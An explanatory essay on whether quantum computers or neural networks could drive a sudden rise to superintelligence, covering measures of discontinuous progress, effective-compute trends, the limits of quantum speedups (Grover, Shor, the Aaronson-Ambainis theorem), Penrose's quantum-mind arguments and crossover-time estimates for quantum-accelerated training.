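# Quantum computing and neural networks as possible causes of a superintelligence breakout

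## What a superintelligence breakout is and what could cause one

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above the human kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual definition in a 2014 book: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". No such system exists yet, but many writers expect one, and some expect it suddenly. A superintelligence breakout is a rise to superintelligence much faster than earlier trends predict. (AI safety researchers also speak of an AI "breaking out" of the computers that confine it, which is a different subject.)

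Two technologies are often named as possible causes: neural networks, the trainable programs behind nearly all present AI, and quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of physical objects. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace the hope that quantum computers could lead to superintelligence through several authors, including Ben Goertzel in 2013 and Roman Yampolskiy in 2018, and reject it. They begin with Bostrom, which slightly overstates his support. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, extrapolated the growth of ordinary processors and mentioned quantum computing only as a "maybe" in a note.

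### Level, speed and steps

In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, so the definition favours neither quantum computers nor neural networks. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are very bad at others, such as holding a conversation.

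*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives a stricter definition. It requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. Both definitions require breadth, which rules out AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Present models are much broader, and Genewein and colleagues credit AI runs of 2026 with a proof about the equations of fluid flow and with finding and patching nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. But they note that today's models are still weak at continual learning and robust planning.

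A definition like this specifies a level of capability but not how quickly AI will reach it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the level from the speed in a simple model. Capability runs from 0, a reference state, to 1, the effective frontier, and progress gets harder near the frontier. By assumption, artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks), sits at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If AI does nothing to speed up its own development, capability reaches the AGI threshold at time 1/r and the superintelligence threshold at 4/r, where r is a baseline rate. So if AGI took five years on that path, superintelligence would take another fifteen. If AI systems help with the research, that fifteen-year gap shrinks, but the thresholds stay the same.

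Growth can also be very fast without any breakout. The best example is the growth of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, a laboratory that adopts it has, in effect, three times as much computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains the term this way. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5 for chips that do more per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They get 11.25 and round it down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion in ten years. If an AI became superintelligent at the end of such a decade, and growth had followed this trend throughout, the event would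 be enormous but would not be a breakout.

A breakout requires progress to depart from its previous trend. The simplest departure is a discontinuity, a jump above the trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same gain. On one record of chess programs' strength, the 2007 jump equaled a bit over five years of progress.

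Departures can also be gradual. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the frontier of the institute's capability index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). Older, non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Even without a sudden jump, two years at the new pace add 28 points instead of 12, a difference equal to about 2.7 years of progress at the old pace.

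The feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, would also work by acceleration. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but it could look much like one to humans. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* tentatively argues that a smooth rise would take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI already in use would keep helping to develop the next AI.

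### Counting the years a step skips

Take a quantity that multiplies by g each year, and suppose a new technology lifts it at once to F times its trend value. Ordinary progress would have needed t years for the same gain, where gᵗ = F. Taking logarithms gives the measure:

years skipped = ln F / ln g

A tenfold gain skips one year of a trend that grows 10x a year, or about 1.7 years (ln 10 / ln 4) of one that grows 4x a year. Genewein and colleagues give 4x a year as the growth in computing power of the largest training runs over the past decade.

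The procedure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which treats straight-line trends similarly. If a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the five years excludes gains that only make up for a slow stretch. In the formula, F already counts only the excess over the trend, so nothing needs to be subtracted. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years substantial and one of a hundred years large, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten clear cases of large discontinuities across all of technology.

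Here is how various gains compare with four trends. The 10x and 4x rates come from Genewein and colleagues, and the other two from Epoch AI.

| Trend | Growth per year | Years skipped by a 2x gain | By a 10x gain | By a 1,000x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10x | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Training compute, largest runs of the past decade | 4x | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
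| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 | 5.8 | 17.3 |

The faster a field already moves, the less surprising a given gain is. Effective compute grows so fast that a ten-year jump would take a ten-billion-fold increase. The size of a jump also depends heavily on which trend it is measured against. A tenfold improvement in chip performance per dollar would equal nearly six years of ordinary chip progress but only about one year of AI progress, because chips are only one of the things that increase effective compute.

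Measuring a gain in effective compute by the years of progress it skips is convenient because nobody knows the exact curve that relates effective compute to capability. If capability depends only on effective compute, a gain that moves effective compute a year ahead also moves capability a year ahead, whatever the curve. This is a strong assumption, since data and the time experiments take also matter. The growth rate of effective compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency alone improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Combined with 5x annual growth in training compute, that guess implies that effective compute grows about 50x a year, so a tenfold gain skips only about seven months.

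### How the two technologies work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it is. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on new examples. For example, a network with a single weight of 2, an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9 outputs 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so a step size of 0.01 moves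 the weight to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the error to about 6.05. Large language models are trained this way with as many as a trillion weights. They first learn to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, then train further on instructions and on tasks with rewards. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large matrices.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, while a qubit's state is a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, called a superposition. The coefficients α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that was measured. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the result is 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. Describing n qubits in general takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, about a million billion for fifty qubits,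 but measuring fifty qubits yields only fifty bits, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and read out the right one. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and researchers know how to do that only for certain problems.

Physical qubits also make errors, because almost any contact with their surroundings disturbs the amplitudes. Engineers therefore encode one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, in several error-prone ones, and check the group for errors without measuring the encoded state. Long calculations need logical qubits, so a machine with many physical qubits may still be able to do little.

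### Three routes to a breakout

Today's AI consists of neural networks, and quantum computers are a proposed addition to it. The standard recipe, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, is to train a large network on human-made data, tune it in several stages and use extra computation when it answers. None of this requires a quantum computer, so neural networks have contributed far more to AI so far. But a breakout depends on how far the next advance would push progress above the current trend, which already includes everything neural networks have achieved.

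A technology's small contribution today is not good evidence that its contribution will stay small. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. The AI field now relies on it to train large systems.

A new technology could cause a breakout by supplying more computing power, through better chips or a quantum machine that does part of the work. It could also supply more efficient methods, adding to algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. (Epoch AI points out that much of this fall may come from better data, so the term is imprecise.) Or it could speed up research, for instance if AI systems did the work of AI researchers or quantum simulations helped find materials for better chips.

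Faster research differs from the other two routes because the lead it creates keeps growing as long as the faster pace lasts. If the trend is tenfold growth per year, a one-off tenfold gain puts the field one year ahead, and it stays one year ahead. Doubling the pace of progress adds a year to the lead for every year the doubled pace continues.

Either of the first two routes could produce a compute overhang, a sudden surplus of computing power that existing methods can use at once. Sources apply the term to different situations, but each involves unused capacity and something that releases it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful systems when the software arrives. In LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, the trigger is a new algorithm that uses existing machines far more efficiently. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers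 laboratories that could quickly scale up training once a legal limit on it lapsed.

### What a candidate has to show

Any candidate, quantum or neural, has to pass three tests. The gain must be large, which the formula turns into years.

The speedup must also apply to work that AI development involves, or it won't advance AI at all. If a machine speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Suppose a quantum computer did a tenth of the work of training a model, and did it a million times faster. Training as a whole would speed up by a factor of about 1.11, equal to about seventeen days of progress on a trend of 10x a year.

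Lastly, the gain must come suddenly. AI Impacts gives a general reason to doubt that it will, because a new product usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week without causing a jump, because those computers already had audio players. The first useful quantum computers could cause a jump only if they were far better from the start than the ordinary chips they replaced, and if they arrived in quantity. Software can be copied in minutes, but hardware has to be built, and even a gigawatt-scale data center full of chips that engineers understand well takes about two years.

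## What quantum computers can and cannot compute faster

Writers who expect quantum computers to produce a superintelligence mostly rely on one of three claims. Some say quantum computers can compute things that no ordinary computer can, others say they try every answer at once, and a few say minds depend on quantum effects that only a quantum computer could reproduce. If any of these were true, quantum hardware would give AI something that adding more ordinary chips can't, and a breakout would be more plausible.

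### Computing what no other machine can

No algorithm can solve some well-defined problems in general. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936 with the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a checking program could always decide this, someone could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts a stop and stops if it predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists. A machine that could solve such problems would be a hypercomputer, and several researchers have proposed building one using quantum effects.

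Grabowska and Gunia direct most of their rebuttal at this idea. On their reading, the case for quantum superintelligence is that superintelligence needs a large increase in computing power, and that quantum computers could provide it by passing the limits ordinary machines are running into. They deny that quantum computers can pass those limits. The belief that they can rests partly on the fact that a qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, so a single qubit could in theory hold infinitely many digits. But in 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that at most n bits of information can be read from n qubits. Quantum machines are also subject to physical limits on how much information a finite region can hold (the Bekenstein bound) and how fast a finite machine can compute (Bremermann's limit).

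Grabowska and Gunia also mention a simpler reason why quantum computers cannot compute anything that ordinary computers cannot. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing the whole list of amplitudes and updating it after every operation. Each added qubit doubles the list, so the simulation soon becomes impractically slow, but with enough time and memory it gives the same results. Since an ordinary computer cannot solve the halting problem, a quantum computer cannot solve it either.

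That rules out hypercomputation but not quantum superintelligence, because a breakout probably wouldn't require computing the uncomputable. Grabowska and Gunia write that reaching a technological singularity with quantum computers "seems to require crossing both barriers", meaning the limit on what machines can solve at all and the limit on what they can solve efficiently, but they don't really argue for it. Humans can't solve the halting problem either, and a superintelligence only has to outperform humans. All the progress of neural networks so far has happened on machines that are subject to Turing's theorem. A quantum computer that finished a year's work in an hour could matter a great deal, even if it solved nothing that an ordinary computer couldn't eventually solve.

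The physical limits on computation are far above current hardware. Bremermann's limit is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter, while a current AI chip performs a few times 10¹⁵ operations per second. This gap of more than thirty orders of magnitude leaves room for any breakout that anyone has described.

Grabowska and Gunia have a better argument, which doesn't depend on hypercomputation. They concede that quantum computers may bring exponential speedups in special cases, and ask whether those cases include anything that general intelligence needs. One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Several studies found a quadratic speedup in choosing actions. But the system also has to carry out the actions and wait for the results, and a quantum computer doesn't make the results arrive faster. Grabowska and Gunia also argue that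 faster AI programs would still be specialists. That argument has weakened since 2024, because current models are much broader than the ones they had in mind.

They were also unsure whether a quantum computer would ever do something that ordinary computers cannot do in practice, a milestone that physicists call quantum supremacy or quantum advantage. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) considers that question closed, barring some breakthrough in theory, but he adds that "actual usefulness is still a question".

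### Trying every answer at once

A quantum computer cannot find the right answer in a single step by checking every candidate at once, as popular accounts claim, because a measurement returns only one candidate, at random. With a million equally weighted candidates, that is no better than guessing. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who runs Google's quantum computing laboratory, predict that AI and quantum computing will merge. They write that a quantum computer can update all 2ⁿ values in one step, but acknowledge that users can exchange only a comparatively small number of bits with it.

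Useful quantum algorithms get around this by cancellation, which works because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. After one application to a qubit in state 0, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. After two applications with no measurement in between, the result is always 0, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first. The two paths to 1 have amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, and the two paths to 0 have amplitude 1/2 each, which add up to 1. Physicists call this interference.

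In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to use interference to search for one marked item among N, given only a test that recognizes it. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes and repeats two steps. First the test flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, then every amplitude a becomes 2m − a, where m is the average amplitude. With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. After the flip the marked one is −1/2 and the average is 1/4, so the three wrong items go to 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the marked one goes to 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, which means a single test is enough to find the item with certainty. In a longer list each round adds at most about 2/√N to the marked amplitude, so the search takes about (π/4)√N rounds. For a million items that is 785 rounds, while an ordinary search needs 500,000 tests on average.

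This is a quadratic speedup, and Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list substantially faster. A search through 2²⁵⁶ candidates still takes about 2¹²⁸ rounds, far beyond any machine. Because quantum operations are slow, a quadratic speedup saves time in practice only on very long computations.

Trying "every answer at once" would matter most for NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. The hardest of them are the NP-complete problems. A machine that solved these efficiently would be a plausible cause of a breakout, because much of AI development has the same form. It is easy to test how well a given set of weights fits the data, and hard to find the best set. Aaronson's *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)* concludes from the search bound that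 quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently by blind search. A cleverer method might exist, but theorists conjecture that none does. Grabowska and Gunia at one point state this conjecture as fact. They also write that the problems quantum computers solve efficiently don't overlap with NP, which is wrong because factoring belongs to both.

Quantum computers do best at factoring. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a number by finding the period of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, we can start with a number such as 7 and divide its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period gives 7², which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. The same method works for large numbers, though it sometimes takes a second or third choice of starting number. But the period for a 600-digit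 number is extremely long, and nobody knows a quick way to find it on an ordinary computer.

A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents in superposition, computes all their remainders, and then applies the quantum Fourier transform. The amplitudes cancel except at frequencies that fit the period. Each measurement gives one of those frequencies, and a few runs are usually enough to work out the period. The period is a property of the whole list of remainders, so the computer can find it without reading out the list.

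Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. Writers usually call this speedup exponential, although the best known classical method takes somewhat less than exponential time. The comparison covers only known methods, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that the evidence against a fast classical method is about fifty years of failure to find one.

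### Why exponential speedups need structure

Shor's algorithm works because its input, a list of remainders, is guaranteed to repeat. Almost no lists do. Only about one in 10²⁹⁸ strings of 1,000 bits, for example, repeats exactly every ten bits. Simon's problem, another early case of a huge quantum speedup, has a similar guarantee. Its input is a function that takes each of its values exactly twice, at points separated by a hidden shift. Computer scientists call such a guarantee a promise. If exponential speedups always need one, then a quantum computer can't speed up thinking in general, and each large gain has to come from a pattern that someone has found.

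Theorists study the question by counting how often an algorithm reads its input, because reads are much easier to bound than running time. According to Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems*, the largest possible gap for problems without structure is quartic, meaning that if a quantum algorithm needs T reads, a classical one needs at most on the order of T⁴. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) showed that the gap is at most a ninth power for problems whose answer doesn't change when the inputs and outputs are shuffled, and they improved this to a seventh power in 2014. They also made a conjecture that would cover far more cases, which went unresolved for seventeen years.

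If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after T reads of a string of bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree d at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average, over random strings, of the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has an influential bit unless it is nearly constant. Specifically, if its variance is at least v, some bit has influence at least (v/d)ᶜ, where c is a fixed number.

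If that holds, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one with few reads. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats with the smaller polynomial that results. Once the polynomial is nearly constant, its value estimates the probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes.

Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019 but withdrew it because of an apparently fatal flaw, according to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves it with c = 7. David Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, where he ran the instances of a non-public Anthropic model that produced the mathematics. The instances wrote the first complete proof on the third day, with c = 22, and then lowered the exponent to 11 and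 to 7. The proof checker Lean confirmed each version. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a second, shorter proof.

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on fractional certificates. A fractional certificate for an input assigns a weight to each bit so that any change to the input that moves the polynomial's value by some amount must flip bits with at least that much total weight. Other researchers had already shown that a polynomial of degree d needs a total weight of only about d² at every input. The new step concerns functions that output only yes or no. If one input gives yes and another gives no, their certificates must share a bit on which the two inputs differ. Otherwise, one could build a third input that agrees with both certificates, and the function would have to output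 both yes and no on it. When the certificates have low total weight, these overlaps together make some bit influential. The proof applies this result to the original polynomial by choosing a threshold and treating values above it as yes.

Turturean also gives the cost of the imitation. To estimate the yes-probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, a classical algorithm needs at most

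(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸) reads.

The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start. As long as the polynomial is still far from constant, each read lowers this total by at least (ε²δ/4T)⁷ on average, so the average number of reads is at most 2T divided by this amount. Allowing 2/δ times as many reads is enough for all but a fraction δ/2 of the inputs, and multiplying the bound on the average by 2/δ gives the formula.

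For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 6.6 × 10³⁴ reads. This is useless in practice, because any input a real computer could store would be far shorter and could be read in full. But the count grows as a fixed power of T, as the conjecture requires. The theorem rules out exponential gaps but allows large polynomial ones.

The "need for structure" theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. The corresponding statement is false for search problems, where the output is a longer answer. Blanc and colleagues point to a problem by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry that a quantum algorithm solves with few reads of a random function, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many. The theorem also applies to most randomly drawn inputs rather than all inputs, so it does not cover the rare inputs with a hidden period on which Shor's and Simon's algorithms work. It counts reads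 of the input rather than computing time, so it does not address the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number, which lies entirely in the calculation after the 2,048 bits have been read. When Blanc and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether quantum computers solve more yes-or-no problems than classical ones when both can consult a shared random function. The theorem shows that proving a slightly stronger form of this claim would require proving something close to an outright separation between quantum and classical computers.

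Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that the result doesn't rule out quantum supremacy, and that most specialists never expected the speedups it excludes. The text, images and computer code that AI uses are nothing like random bits, so the theorem doesn't forbid an exponential gain from learning on them. It does rule out the easy route, in which a quantum computer would get such a gain on yes-or-no judgments about typical random data without anyone first finding a pattern.

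### Minds that depend on quantum effects

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that human understanding goes beyond computation, with mathematics as his main example. He starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that can't be proved from the rules. A computer that follows the rules will therefore never prove it. Penrose argues that a human mathematician who understands the rules can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician isn't following any such rules.

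The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. It is true only if the rules are consistent, and people have no general way of knowing whether a complicated set of rules is consistent, least of all any rules that might describe their own brains. Both a person and a computer can prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent.

Because the known laws of physics appear to be computable, Penrose looked for the missing ingredient in undiscovered physics, specifically in the process that turns a superposition into a single outcome. In the 1990s, he and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, protein tubes that serve as scaffolding inside neurons. Their theory requires superpositions to last long enough to affect thought.

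In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long quantum superpositions would survive in the brain. Collisions with nearby ions and water molecules, and the electrical pull of distant ions, destroy superpositions in a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated that this takes about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for an excitation in a microtubule. The processes that matter for thinking take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times longer than Tegmark's microtubule figure. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modeled the wrong kind of superposition. They calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and reached the required range only by adding assumptions about how the cell shields its microtubules. Both estimates come from models of warm, wet tissue, not measurements, but the burden of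 proof is on those who claim that superpositions last long enough to affect thinking.

If Penrose and Hameroff are right that no algorithm can reproduce a human mind, then the quantum computers that engineers are building cannot reproduce one either. These machines obey ordinary quantum mechanics, so an ordinary computer can simulate them, however slowly. Grabowska and Gunia cite Penrose for the idea of a quantum mind that runs on a quantum computer, but his argument counts equally against quantum and ordinary computers.

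Neural networks on ordinary chips now produce proofs in mathematics, the subject of Penrose's argument from Gödel. They proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses several greater results found with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't strictly refute Penrose's argument. Lean can check the Aaronson–Ambainis proof line by line, so it lies within formal rules, and Penrose could still deny that the networks understand it. But the proofs show that a machine can do mathematics at the research frontier without any quantum ingredient, and a superintelligence would need only that kind of performance, whether or not it understood what it was doing.

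Spiropulu and Neven connect quantum effects with consciousness and free will rather than with mathematics. They argue that ordinary hardware leaves no room for choice because it is deterministic, and that adding a random number generator doesn't create any. They build on a proposal by Neven and others that a moment of consciousness, which is also the moment of choice, arises whenever a quantum state enters a superposition of two or more configurations. The proposal relies on the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. The equations of that interpretation are also deterministic, so if determinism rules out free will on a chip, it isn't clear why the same problem doesn't arise here.

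They propose linking quantum states in a person's brain to a quantum computer, without destroying the superpositions, to test whether the person's conscious experience expands in a controlled way. The first steps would be experiments with the anesthetic xenon on fruit flies and on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. Spiropulu and Neven report early, unpublished data in which different isotopes of xenon have different strengths as anesthetics. Isotopes have nearly identical chemistry and differ in their nuclei, so a confirmed difference would be surprising and would suggest that nuclear properties affect anesthesia. That would still be far from showing that brains compute with superpositions. Even if consciousness did require superpositions, an unconscious machine could still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns performance.

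Spiropulu and Neven also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Information is always stored in physical things, so physics determines which operations are possible, and they expect the most advanced AI to eventually use the richest set physics allows. They predict this will happen by AI's hundredth anniversary, which is 2056 counting from the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. This is a reasonable long-run forecast. But a richer set of operations is worth having only where its advantage outweighs the extra resources it requires, and a merger spread over thirty years needn't involve a breakout.

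### The known applications

Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy known algorithms for which quantum computers scale better than ordinary ones, and they consider many of these useful for AI. In their table of machine learning uses, however, they note that speedups beyond quadratic exist only for very specific optimization problems.

Quantum computers offer their clearest advantage in simulating molecules and materials. These obey quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer can represent their behavior with its own amplitudes, while an exact simulation on an ordinary computer needs a list of numbers that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Spiropulu and Neven propose using quantum computers as programmable laboratories that produce training data for ordinary AI. One of their examples is simulating the electrons in the hot, dense fuel of a fusion experiment. Each experiment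 lasts a nanosecond or less, and they estimate that collecting one second's worth of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. They say the advantage is weaker for static properties, such as those of a molecule in its lowest energy state, because ordinary methods can sometimes approximate these well but fail to simulate motion.

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson gives a short list of known applications, which he thinks has changed little in 25 years. Quantum computers can simulate quantum physics and chemistry, and they can break much of the cryptography now in use. Eventually they should also bring modest benefits for optimization, machine learning and other areas. Simulation could help AI indirectly, by providing scientific data or materials for better chips, while code-breaking would do little to make an AI more capable. Any direct help would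 therefore come from the modest benefits, and Aaronson expects it will probably take a while before these give quantum computers a practical advantage over classical ones.

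## When a quantum computer would train a neural network faster

The modest benefits on Aaronson's list, such as faster optimization and machine learning, could still matter to AI if they were large enough on the jobs AI developers run. That depends on the crossover point, the problem size and running time beyond which the quantum method beats the ordinary one. The crossover point differs greatly between quadratic and exponential speedups.

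### Quadratic speedups

A quantum computer could train a neural network faster than ordinary chips only by needing fewer steps, because each of its steps is slower. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, current quantum technology is unlikely ever to run elementary operations faster than ordinary chips do.

Much of the slowness comes from error correction. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips one qubit if two others are both 1, which lets it compute an ordinary AND. A machine that uses the leading error-correcting code can't apply this gate directly to logical qubits. It first has to make a special state by purifying noisier copies, a process called distillation. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimate that one Toffoli gate takes about 165 rounds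 of error correction at a microsecond each, or roughly 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip computes an AND in well under a nanosecond.

Suppose a quantum computer solves a problem in M steps of t_q seconds each. With a quadratic speedup, ordinary computers need M² steps of t_c seconds each, and they can share the work among P processors. The quantum computer takes M t_q seconds and the ordinary ones take M² t_c / P. The two times are equal when M = P t_q / t_c, and putting this M back into the quantum time gives

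crossover time = P t_q² / t_c

If a quantum step takes a millisecond and an ordinary step a microsecond, the crossover time is one second against a single processor, about 12 days against a million processors, and 32 years against a billion.

At the crossover, the quantum computer is only as fast as the ordinary processors. Its speedup, which is the ordinary running time divided by the quantum running time, equals the quantum running time divided by the crossover time. So to be ten times faster than the million processors, the quantum computer would need a job that takes it almost four months and would take them more than three years. This makes a sudden jump less likely, since the first quantum computer to pass the crossover would gain almost no speed.

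Splitting a search of N items among K quantum computers makes it only √K times faster, because each machine still needs about √(N/K) steps. The same algebra then has P/K in place of P, so a thousand quantum computers do no better against a million processors than one does against a thousand.

The crossover time grows in proportion to P/t_c, the total speed of the ordinary machines. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year. To keep the crossover time against frontier clusters from rising, quantum steps would have to get about 2.2 times faster every year.

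Babbush and colleagues at Google's quantum computing laboratory put realistic numbers into the formula. In the case most generous to the quantum computer, a step needs only 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on one processor core. The crossover time is then 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores it is about a year, and they point out that a quantum computer might need thousands of cores anyway to decode its errors. They also calculated crossover times for simulated annealing, a method that looks for a good solution by making random changes. On a problem with 512 variables, the crossover time is 320 days against one core and 880 years against a thousand.

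Because t_q is squared in the formula, better hardware would shorten these times quickly. In the 880-year case, Toffoli gates ten times faster would cut the crossover time to 8.8 years, gates a hundred times faster to 32 days, and gates a thousand times faster to 7.7 hours. Babbush and colleagues think that many more physical qubits could make the gates ten to a hundred times faster. A thousandfold improvement would probably take a major breakthrough, but quadratic speedups could then become useful rather abruptly.

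Training a neural network is a worse case than these because every step involves so much arithmetic. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared a single ordinary chip with a future quantum computer, optimistically assumed to have 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond gates. The chip could do 550 trillion low-precision multiplications a second and the quantum computer 10,500. If each step of the algorithm is a single multiplication, the crossover time is about two months, and it grows in proportion to the number of multiplications per step. Running a network with a million weights on one example takes at least a million multiplications, which gives a crossover time of about 160,000 years.

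Quantum search for good weights is also useful only if it is faster than the best ordinary training method. Grover's algorithm is quadratically faster than trying every possible setting of the weights, but nobody trains networks that way. Even for a network with only 1,000 one-bit weights, Grover's algorithm would need around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, while gradient descent reaches a good setting in far fewer.

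Higher-order speedups look much better. With a quartic speedup, where the ordinary method needs M⁴ steps to the quantum computer's M, the crossover time in the annealing example is under five hours even against a million cores. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that a practical advantage takes at least a cubic or quartic speedup. But Babbush and colleagues could name only a few quartic speedups, and none is a general method for training neural networks. Hoefler and colleagues consider many current approaches to quantum-accelerated training, all with quadratic speedups, likely dead ends.

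### Quantum computing as a compute overhang

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) recommend treating a quantum computer as a black box that accelerates existing algorithms, because quantum computing had so far produced faster solutions to problems that people had already stated precisely, but no new ways of stating problems. They argue that it would create a compute overhang but not much of an "insight overhang". It might also make practical some AI algorithms that researchers had dismissed as too slow, and they worry that these could be more opaque or less safe.

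This is probably the most natural route from quantum computers to a breakout. However, Sevilla and Moreno did not estimate how slow quantum steps would be. Once their accelerator has the overhead of error correction, a quadratic speedup releases an overhang only for jobs that run far past the crossover time. Exponential speedups could still release an overhang.

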